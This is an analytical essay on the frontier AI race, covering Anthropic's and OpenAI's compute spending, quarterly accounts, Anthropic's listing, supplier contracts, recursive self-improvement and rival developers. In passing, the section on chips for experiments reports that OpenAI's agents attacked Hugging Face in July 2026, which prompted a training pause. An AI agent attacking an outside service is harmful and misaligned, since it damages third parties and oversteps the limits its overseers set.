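Epoch finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that OpenAI would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic would spend about $29 billion that year if its fourth quarter matched its third. If both companies' spending kept growing at these rates, Anthropic's annual spending would pass OpenAI's in 2028.

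Anthropic's capacity may catch up sooner. Some outside forecasters expected each company to have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. Anthropic's spending has understated its capacity before. In 2025 it spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing but ended the year with about three-quarters as much power. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and that Trainium and TPU chips may cost it less than Nvidia's.

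Anthropic also devotes a large share of its compute to research. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that, or 66%, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27%, down from 44% a year earlier. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025.

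If Anthropic had used two-thirds of its December 2025 fleet for research and other internal work, that would have been about 790,000 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 870,000 for OpenAI's research. The shares of compute used in these estimates come from different periods, so the comparison is only an illustration. Still, the two companies were probably closer in research compute than in total compute.

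OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep expanding their computing power this fast until 2030. Together they used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, a case Epoch AI considers, they would be using about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Demand may already be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the supply of AI output is multiplying by three to four each year and demand by about ten. A long shortage would favour Google, which designs its own chips and can choose to keep them.

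### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November to add results for July to September. A week later OpenAI, which is still private, gave investors figures for the same quarter. In the table, Anthropic's figures come from the filing, as reported in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), and OpenAI's come from Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* and The Tribune's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses*.

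| July–September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Growth one quarter earlier | more than 140% | 18% |
| Adjusted operating result | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |

"Adjusted" results leave out some costs, and companies choose which ones. By the standard measure, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It blamed the loss on $5 billion of computing capacity bought on short contracts, which cost far more than long ones. The company earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter and about $1.71 in the third.

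The prospectus also reports a much larger loss, $104 billion over nine months, but that figure is a poor measure of whether Anthropic can pay its bills. Most of it, $94.3 billion, came from notes that investors can exchange for shares and from similar instruments. The value of what Anthropic owed those investors rose with the company's own value, but no cash left the company as a result.

OpenAI's losses are a more serious problem. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that the company's adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109%, but its loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Even if the loss stopped growing, OpenAI would need about $185 billion from investors and lenders between October 2026 and the end of 2030.

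### Was OpenAI's run rate $50 billion or $70 billion?

A run rate is recent revenue, often a single month's, scaled up to a year. News reports in the autumn of 2026 gave two figures for OpenAI's September run rate, about $50 billion and about $70 billion.

The gap mainly came from an attempt to make OpenAI's figure comparable with Anthropic's, according to a person quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as a cost. OpenAI leaves such sales out of its revenue. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) instead attributes the gap to investors who heard that revenue had grown by 70% and added that growth to an August figure of $40 billion.

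Whichever account is right, $50 billion is the figure that fits OpenAI's own revenue. A $70 billion run rate would mean about $5.8 billion in September, leaving only $4.2 billion of the quarter's $10 billion for July and August. That is an average of $2.1 billion a month, less than in the spring, when OpenAI was smaller.

The same accounting difference affects the comparison with Anthropic. According to a Reuters analysis, half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud partners, which kept about 16% of it. If those proportions held in the third quarter of 2026, subtracting the partners' cut would lower Anthropic's revenue from $17.0 billion to about $15.6 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion. Leaving out partner sales altogether, as OpenAI does, would lower it to about $8.5 billion, below OpenAI's. The first adjustment is better for judging who can pay for more chips, because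 Anthropic receives the rest of the money from partner sales.

### The listing and OpenAI's private money

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion in all, the largest share offering in history. The shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Some of the money may have gone to existing shareholders, since Anthropic's plan also let them sell shares.

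OpenAI raised $11 billion privately in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion (Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026)). At the third-quarter rate, the $11 billion would cover about three months of losses and the full $20 billion less than six, not counting any cash left from earlier rounds. OpenAI aims to go public in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Altman had said in September that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", citing safety concerns.

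### Alphabet's position

Google DeepMind doesn't have to persuade outside investors that it will make a profit. Epoch compares the size of Google's advertising business to that of Meta's, which brings in more than $200 billion a year. In 2025, Alphabet reported $16.76 billion in shared costs, mostly for AI research, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development. Alphabet can therefore fund research on nearly OpenAI's scale with less than a tenth of its advertising revenue. Its own chips also cost it less than rented ones, so each dollar probably buys more compute.

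Data centres are a heavier burden. According to Epoch, capital spending on buildings and equipment now takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. So even Google is using outside money, though it can cut back on construction without putting the company at risk.

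The bigger danger for Google DeepMind is that Alphabet decides to use its chips for something else, such as advertising or renting them to Anthropic. Alphabet could drop out of the race this way even with plenty of money. Epoch notes that some industry observers think Google's confidence in DeepMind weakened during 2026.

### What has Anthropic promised to pay?

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $266 billion to $895 billion because they count different things:

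- **$265.6 billion** is the minimum that Anthropic had agreed to purchase as of 30 June 2026. It excludes leases of equipment.
- **$542–567 billion** comes from Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It combines $417 billion of deals that start in 2026 or 2027 with an estimated $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.
- **$782–807 billion** is Tom's Hardware's own sum of nine deals named in the first prospectus. It mixes minimums, maximums and estimates.
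- **$895.4 billion** is Anthropic's total in the amended prospectus. It covers both purchases and leases, and "substantially all" of it is for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

Forlini is probably wrong to date the $417 billion to 31 December 2025. Tom's Hardware reports minimum purchases of only about $55 billion at that date, and Anthropic signed many of its largest deals in 2026.

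The last total is the most complete, but it runs to 2045 (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026)). Shorter-term figures are more useful for the race to AGI. Anthropic expects to incur $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, and $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 (The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*). The listing was large enough to cover that first year, after which the commitments average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030.

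Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, roughly three times its third-quarter pace, to support that spending at its third-quarter ratio of revenue to compute. It would get there in less than a year at 47% growth a quarter, but growth has already slowed sharply. If growth stalled, Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon minimum payments, whether or not it used the capacity.

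Anthropic doesn't need to have all of this money in advance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders financed more than 1 GW of TPUs for Anthropic, which agreed to lease them for five years. A company created for the deal arranged to borrow $34.5 billion to buy the TPUs and will repay the debt from Anthropic's lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of this protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which is unprotected and ranks behind the rest for repayment.

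The owners of five data centres borrowed $15.2 billion to build them under a similar arrangement. Google guarantees part of the rent that Fluidstack, the intermediary between the owners and Anthropic, has to pay.

Epoch concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to limit compute growth in the near term. That seems right for 2027 but less certain for 2030, because the two arrangements together raised only about a ninth of the costs Anthropic expects to incur by then. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that partners may fail to raise the money for chips they have promised to supply.

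### Suppliers that are also rivals

Four of Anthropic's largest suppliers also compete with it in AI. Tom's Hardware lists the terms:

| Supplier | Value of contract | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
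| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

Google's true share is larger, because Anthropic also leases Google's TPUs through Broadcom for about $161 billion. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans from its orders.

SpaceX is the supplier most able to hurt Anthropic quickly. Its AI unit trains the Grok models, but in 2026 SpaceX rented all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. The contract reaches full size in December 2026, at about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill for the summer. SpaceX can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Epoch suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium for Colossus,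 in which case Colossus makes up a smaller share of its chips than of its spending. Even so, replacing that much capacity in three months would be very hard.

Google and Amazon have more reason to keep supplying Anthropic with chips because they are among its largest shareholders. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. Google has committed up to $40 billion. If either cut off the supply, it would lose a huge customer and damage its own investment.

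Anthropic's big investors have less control than the size of their stakes suggests. Amazon's first $8 billion converts into non-voting shares, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and Anthropic's founders hold a majority of votes on key matters.

Anthropic is making itself less reliant on its rivals' cloud services through a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which partners build and run data centres for it and it leases the equipment. The programme does less to reduce its reliance on Google, which designs the TPUs that Anthropic leases from Broadcom and guarantees rent on some of the buildings.

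OpenAI also depends on other companies for computing power. It rents from Microsoft, which is also a large shareholder, and from Oracle, under a deal worth $300 billion over five years (Futurism's *The Amount of Money OpenAI Lost Last Quarter* (2025)). It has also signed cloud contracts with Amazon and Google. Google now supplies both of its main rivals, so it earns money from their growth even when their models outperform its own.

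### Did the listing leave a two-company race?

In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, the finance writer Pejic (2026) argues in Fortune, mainly on financial grounds, that the race is now between Anthropic and Google. Frontier models need enormous amounts of capital, which Anthropic can now raise on the stock market and OpenAI can't yet. Because Anthropic's debut was good but not spectacular, he thinks investors would value OpenAI, which has lower revenue and heavier losses, at much less than $1.25 trillion. OpenAI would then have to go public at a lower valuation or stay private and raise less.

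OpenAI's finances are the weakest of the three, as Pejic argues. He also points out that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to AI models, nearly double OpenAI's share. If investors lost interest in AI in 2027, OpenAI would probably have to cut its research before the other two did.

The evidence does not show that OpenAI is already out of the race. Pejic puts OpenAI's operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's. The published figures, $10.9 billion and $567 million, give a ratio of about 19, and even that compares an adjusted loss with an unadjusted one. OpenAI's revenue growth has recovered while Anthropic's has slowed. OpenAI's valuation rose from $852 billion earlier in the year to $1.25 trillion in November. Stock market investors also look more receptive than Pejic's argument requires, since Anthropic's shares passed $110 on 1 December, about a third above the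 offering price.

Money lets a company keep competing, but his claim that it often translates directly into better models is also doubtful. By Epoch's median estimates, Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but its models weren't as good. Anthropic took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index in June 2026, although it had started the year with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute.

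OpenAI planned to spend far more on compute in 2026 than Anthropic was on course to spend, and its GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two highest-ranked models that November. Even if OpenAI runs short of money in 2028, it could already have built AGI in 2027. The later AGI arrives, the more OpenAI's losses hurt its chances and the more Google's advertising income helps Google DeepMind.

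## Would a small lead grow once AI does AI research?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were only weeks apart in 2026. A lead could matter more once AI does most AI research, because the company with the best model would then also have the best researchers. The follower would most likely stay about as many months behind as before, but each month would bring more progress, so the same delay would mean a larger gap in capability. The lead would grow in months only if rivals' research sped up less than the leader's had at the same stage.

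### How the feedback loop works

A company's researchers use its best model to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, so the company needs less computing power to reach a given capability. It can then train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model helps more with the next round. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, though some keep the term for AI that needs no human help. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, describes the full version as AI that can build its own successors. Anthropic said it had not reached that point.

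The loop doesn't have to run away, because improvements also get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI's help outweighs that difficulty. Progress speeds up by itself, without any more staff or chips, if

a + (b × c) > 1

Each letter is the percentage effect of a 1% increase in something else:

- a is the direct effect of algorithmic efficiency on the rate of new improvements. It is low when past discoveries leave only harder ones to make.
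- b is the effect of AI capabilities on the rate of new improvements.
- c is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capabilities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.4 and c is 0.8. If b is 0.5, the total is 0.8, and progress slows down unless the company keeps adding people and chips. If b rises to 0.9, the total is 1.12, and progress speeds up even if the company adds neither.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to meet this condition. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. So the loop is probably too weak to sustain itself for now, though the 9% is a rough estimate and seems to be rising.

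It also gives a rough idea of how much a lead helps. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. If each point adds 9%, the better model would have made OpenAI's research about 19% more productive than Anthropic's, all else being equal. At 15% a point, the advantage would be 32%. OpenAI's advantage in computing power was larger, at nearly 50% at the end of 2025.

### What the three companies have measured

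Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's research and development that Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work under human supervision. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the index had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the result depends partly on Claude's assessment of itself.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running coding agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. Before June, the agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher by agent use was using more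 than $600 of AI a day at customer prices.

The 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. Eight hours spent on a failed task add as much to the total as eight hours spent on a successful one.

OpenAI's data on success are more useful. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and left out the unclear cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also found that high-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' output, so people were still choosing what to work on.

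Google has published less on this question. It has reported that AI generates 75% of its new code, but that figure covers the whole company, including products unrelated to training Gemini. Its research agents are better evidence. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It made one important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.

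All these figures come from the companies themselves, and each company measured something different. Anthropic's 26% is a share of work, OpenAI's 3.1 is a ratio of hours and Google's 75% is a share of code, so the figures can't show which company has automated the most research.

### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the progress

Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but the company has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its overall progress.

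AlphaEvolve's result shows how both can be true. A large gain in one step does little for the total if the other steps take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, and the steps have to follow one another, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If Claude instantly did the 26% of the work it leads and gave no help with the rest, Anthropic's research would run only 1.35 times as fast. Even with instant AI, doubling the pace would require automating half of the work, and a fivefold speed-up would require automating 80%. Claude also helps with work it does not lead, so the true speed-up could be higher than 1.35. But human code review has already become Anthropic's new bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

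Bottlenecks can also ease. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's internal tests, Claude's speed-up of AI training code rose from 3 times to 52 times. Claude also proposed the better next step in 64% of 129 research cases. The second result matters more because OpenAI's researchers still do most of that kind of work themselves. If that result holds up in everyday research, automation could soon reach the stages that now limit the overall pace.

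### What Anthropic told investors

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and writes that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. This is his summary of the October prospectus, not a quotation. Even if it is accurate, companies use a prospectus to warn investors about almost anything that could hurt them, including falling behind. The claim would show that Anthropic considers the loop commercially essential, but not that the first company to close it will win.

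The passages that news outlets quoted from Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November are about danger. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning, based on internal measurements and what it expects from its next models, that it might soon reach its safety framework's threshold for progress greatly accelerated by AI. Anthropic had concluded that no existing model crossed the threshold, though it was still evaluating the data. The article also gives the sceptics' view that such a warning serves as advertising too, since investors may like the idea of a model that improves itself.

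Anthropic also makes an admission that is harder to explain as advertising. It says it has failed to notice large increases in its own pace of development until after they happened, and that this could happen again. The Romanian news report *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale* quotes the same passage. If a company can miss its own acceleration, its rivals could easily miss it too, so a leader might begin to pull away months before anyone knew.

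### What a two-month lead becomes at five times the speed

Suppose one company is two months ahead of another and both are progressing at the same pace. The leader then automates enough of its research to go five times faster. The follower reaches the same point two months later and speeds up by the same amount. The table measures progress in months of work at the original pace, counting from the moment the leader speeds up.

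| Calendar months since the leader sped up | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Capability gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 months |
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 6 | 2 months |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 months |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 2 months |

The follower stays two months behind because it does everything the leader did two months later. But after the second month, the leader is ahead by as much progress as either company used to make in ten months. At the recent rate of about 14 ECI points a year, the gap grows from 2.3 points to 11.7. That is the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out more than eight months apart.

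The result depends on the follower getting the same speed-up. If it had fewer chips for experiments and sped up only threefold, it would fall further behind in time as well. A year after the leader sped up, it would have made 60 months of progress and the follower 30, and the lag would have grown from two months to six.

If the speed-up were temporary, the gap would shrink again once the follower had made the same gains. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI makes fast progress on the parts of training it is good at and then runs out of easy gains. For example, if the software that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, research can at most double its efficiency. If the fivefold pace lasts for 20 months' worth of progress and research then returns to its old speed, the leader reaches that limit in month 4 and the follower in month 6. By then the gap has shrunk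 from ten months of progress back to two.

### How followers catch up

In practice, knowledge, people and models pass between companies, which lets followers take shortcuts that the example leaves out.

Researchers often change employers, and they take with them knowledge of which approaches failed, which published papers rarely cover. California law makes this easier by voiding most non-compete agreements. Several people have followed Anthropic's founders from OpenAI to Anthropic, including Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, in May 2024, and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman that August. Automation could reduce how much rivals learn this way. If AI agents run most of the experiments, each employee may know less of what the company has learned, and fewer people need to know about any one discovery.

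Published research used to spread ideas even faster. All three companies build on the transformer, a model design that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers now keep more of their methods secret, but just knowing that something works also helps a rival. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It didn't explain how it had trained them, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model in January 2025 and published its method.

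Four months was quick for an idea to spread in 2024, but much more would happen in that time if research sped up. At five times the speed, four months would contain 20 months of progress at the old pace. An idea that takes four months to spread also mainly helps companies further behind, because a rival only two months behind will probably have found it already. Leaks therefore limit how many months behind a follower can fall, but the gap in capability can still be very large.

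A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Distillation takes fewer resources than discovering everything from scratch, but copying what the leader's model does doesn't teach the follower how to build the next one. The follower also needs access to the model, so it can't distill one that the leader keeps for internal use.

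A rival could steal a model even if the leader had not released it. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to attack weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A thief would immediately catch up to where the leader was when it built the stolen model. Once models can do research, the thief would also get the leader's automated researchers, but without enough computing power to run them it would soon start falling behind again.

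### Buying the leader's tools

Rivals can buy access to the leader's model instead of stealing it, if it is for sale. Suppose in the earlier example the leader puts its new model on sale after one month and the follower can use it as well as the leader can. The follower then speeds up a month earlier than it otherwise would. The gap stops growing at six months of progress instead of ten, and the lag falls from two months to about five weeks.

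This gives the leader a reason to keep its best model for itself or refuse to sell it to competitors. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, according to WIRED, because its terms prohibit customers from using Claude to build competing models. But Anthropic and OpenAI need revenue to pay for their chips, and a model good enough to speed up AI research would be worth a lot to other customers too.

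Holding a model back for safety reasons, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, has a similar effect. But Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that many other AI companies might have models of that class within 6 to 12 months, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Anthropic evidently did not expect restricted access to protect its lead for long.

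### Chips for experiments

An AI researcher can propose a thousand training methods in a day, but testing them requires chips. If AI labour and experiments can't substitute for each other, progress will soon depend on the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an inconclusive attempt to estimate how far one can replace the other. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but its available compute had also grown a lot, so agents may not account for most of the increase. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

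A shortage of chips would slow the leader and so keep the capability gap small. If good ideas became plentiful but experiments still needed many chips, a company with slightly worse models and many more chips could also overtake the leader. None of the three companies had an overwhelming advantage in chips at the end of 2025.

Safety concerns can also make part of a company's compute unavailable. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. When the company placed stricter controls on Astra in August, the compute going to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, but the most advanced work slowed.

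A two-week pause shortens a leader's lead by two weeks, however fast research is moving. If research is running five times faster, the leader also loses ten weeks of progress at the old pace. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped in September that the whole industry would slow down. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change who is in front. It also states in its prospectus that it does not expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without substantial human oversight. That oversight would slow Anthropic for longer than a pause would, and a rival that accepted less of it might go faster.

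### When would the leader pull away?

Followers would be most at risk of falling further behind if the leader had a strong feedback loop and kept its best model private. They would still be using older tools, and little of what the leader learned would reach them in time to help. The leader would also need enough chips to test its AI researchers' ideas. If it had far more chips than anyone else, its followers' research would speed up less and the time lag between them would grow.

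A company can also extend its lead through revenue. Cunningham and colleagues include a second loop, in which better models earn more money, which buys more compute, which makes better models. They consider it obvious that this is already happening within AI companies. This loop is slower than the research loop because chips and data centres take time to arrive, and so far it hasn't let any company pull away from its rivals. Anthropic earned more than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, but OpenAI took back the ECI record in September.

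The companies will probably stay close if the speed-up is modest, if they keep selling their best models and if experiments remain the main limit. Those conditions mostly held in late 2026. Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of its pace, and the estimated strength of the feedback loop was well below the level needed to sustain itself. The strength is rising, though, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have models they don't sell to the public. Rivals therefore look more likely to trail the leader by a few months, with a much wider capability gap, than to fall behind permanently or stay nearly tied as they are today.

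A widening lead might bring a company closer to AGI under some definitions than under others. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI improves most easily at tasks whose results a computer can check, so a leader could get far ahead in coding and mathematics but gain much less in writing, judgement or robotics. That might satisfy an investor, but it would not meet Hassabis's definition of AGI.

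Google could do the most to make a research lead last, because it owns its chips and has the least need to sell its best model. But of the three companies, it has published the least evidence that AI is speeding up its research.

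## Could a developer outside the three get there first?

A developer outside the three probably won't build AGI first unless all three have setbacks or it finds a method they don't have. Meta and SpaceX have the chips to compete, but their models trail. China's best models are only months behind, but export controls limit the chips available for training the next ones. New laboratories such as Safe Superintelligence have even less computing power.

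The table shows where some outsiders' models rank on Arena, the site where users vote for the better answer. IT之家 published the rankings for 23–29 November 2026. GLM 5.3's rank is from the week before. A dash means the published lists give no rank.

| Developer | Overall | Front-end coding |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Wonder, 4th (1512) | none in the top ten |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 22nd (1488) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 17th (1683) |
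| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max, 26th (1484) | Qwen4 Max, 9th (1752) |
| Zhipu | GLM 5.3, 30th (1482) | — |
| DeepSeek | — | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 22nd (1659) |
| Thinking Machines | — | Inkling 2 Small, 28th (1642) |
| SpaceXAI | none in the top ten | Grok 4.7, 29th (1639) |
| Xiaomi | — | MiMo V2.6 Flash, 30th (1637) |

Arena's scores work like chess ratings. If one model is d points above another, voters should prefer its answer in this share of comparisons:

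1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Gemini 4 Carbon leads the overall ranking with a score of 1527, so it should win about 56% of votes against Kimi K3. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in front-end coding with 1822 and should win about 60% of votes against Qwen4 Max and 74% against Grok 4.7. These gaps reflect voters' preferences and can be much smaller than the gaps in the models' abilities.

### Why does SpaceX rent chips to its rivals?

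SpaceXAI was close to the front in the summer of 2026. On 12 August its Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Grok 4.6's list price was at least 60% lower than either rival's.

SpaceXAI had fallen back by November. On the 10th, Musk said that Grok 4.8, still in training, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 in two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). If he is right, SpaceXAI will reach that level about four months after Anthropic did. He offered no test results. Anthropic had released the stronger Fable 5.2 the day before he spoke.

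SpaceX has plenty of chips and is willing to spend. It invested $19.6 billion in buildings and equipment between July and September, $16.4 billion of it for AI, and expects to keep spending at about that level. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that its AI revenue nearly tripled in a quarter to $7.6 billion. But most of that revenue came from renting out computing capacity. KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* describes the business as "closer to a cloud provider's than an AI lab's".

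One customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026). If Anthropic spent all of that money on computing, it accounted for about two-thirds of the AI unit's revenue. Google also rents computing capacity from SpaceX, reportedly for around $920 million a month.

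The simplest explanation is that SpaceX earns more from the chips when Anthropic uses them. Grok Bot, an agent that carries out tasks on its own cloud computer, had roughly 800,000 paying weekly users, and in October Musk called it the fastest-growing product he had ever seen. By 1 November SpaceX had cut those users' limits, and Musk said the service cost far too much to run for the revenue it brought in. Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026) adds that SpaceX could rent the same chips to other laboratories at higher rates.

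Renting out data centres could also help SpaceX pay for a later attempt. Its AI spending was more than twice its AI revenue, so without its tenants it would have had to find billions more each quarter. SpaceX also keeps the data centres, and it could have the capacity back by mid-2027 because its Anthropic contracts can be ended on 90 days' notice from early that year.

Both explanations can be true, but a company that expected to build AGI within months would be unlikely to rent so much of its computing power to a stronger rival. This suggests that SpaceX doesn't expect Grok to win soon. If it takes the capacity back in 2027 to train its own models, that will be good evidence that its expectations have changed.

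A merger with Tesla, Musk's car and robot company, would help if AGI is defined to include physical work. Barclays suggested in October that the two companies might soon announce a merger, but neither had committed to one.

### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta has the strongest resources of any outsider. Its laboratory had nearly as much computing power as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Meta's advertising business can pay for more. Because Meta has no cloud business, it is under less pressure than Google to rent its chips to competitors. But it needs many of its chips for the algorithms that choose posts and advertisements, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

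Muse Wonder is ahead of every Anthropic and OpenAI model in Arena's overall ranking, but that may only mean people enjoy its answers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took the top ten places in front-end coding. Meta's other November release, Muse Ember, is a cheap model for repetitive tasks that a bigger model has planned. PYMNTS reported that it costs $0.10 per million input tokens (fragments of text somewhat shorter than a word).

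Meta's main obstacle is turning its resources into better models. It could still become a leader quickly, as Anthropic did with less computing power than OpenAI, and it can afford several failed attempts first.

Microsoft and Amazon are also among the five largest owners of AI chips, but Epoch AI judges their labs much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. Microsoft trains its own MAI models, and Amazon trains its Nova models. Neither company had a model in Arena's top ten, overall or for front-end coding.

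Microsoft and Amazon have weak incentives to catch up. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs through 2032, and Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic, so each would profit if its partner built AGI. They also rent chips to those partners, and any chip their own researchers use can't be rented to a customer. But Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI lets it pursue AGI by itself, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft a month later.

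### China's developers

Alibaba probably has the best mix of models and resources among the Chinese developers. It runs a large cloud business, and its Qwen4 Max was the only model from outside the three in Arena's top ten for front-end coding. An earlier model, Qwen3.8 Max, had the top score in August on a test of AI agents in banking, with 51.3% to Grok 4.6's 50.7%.

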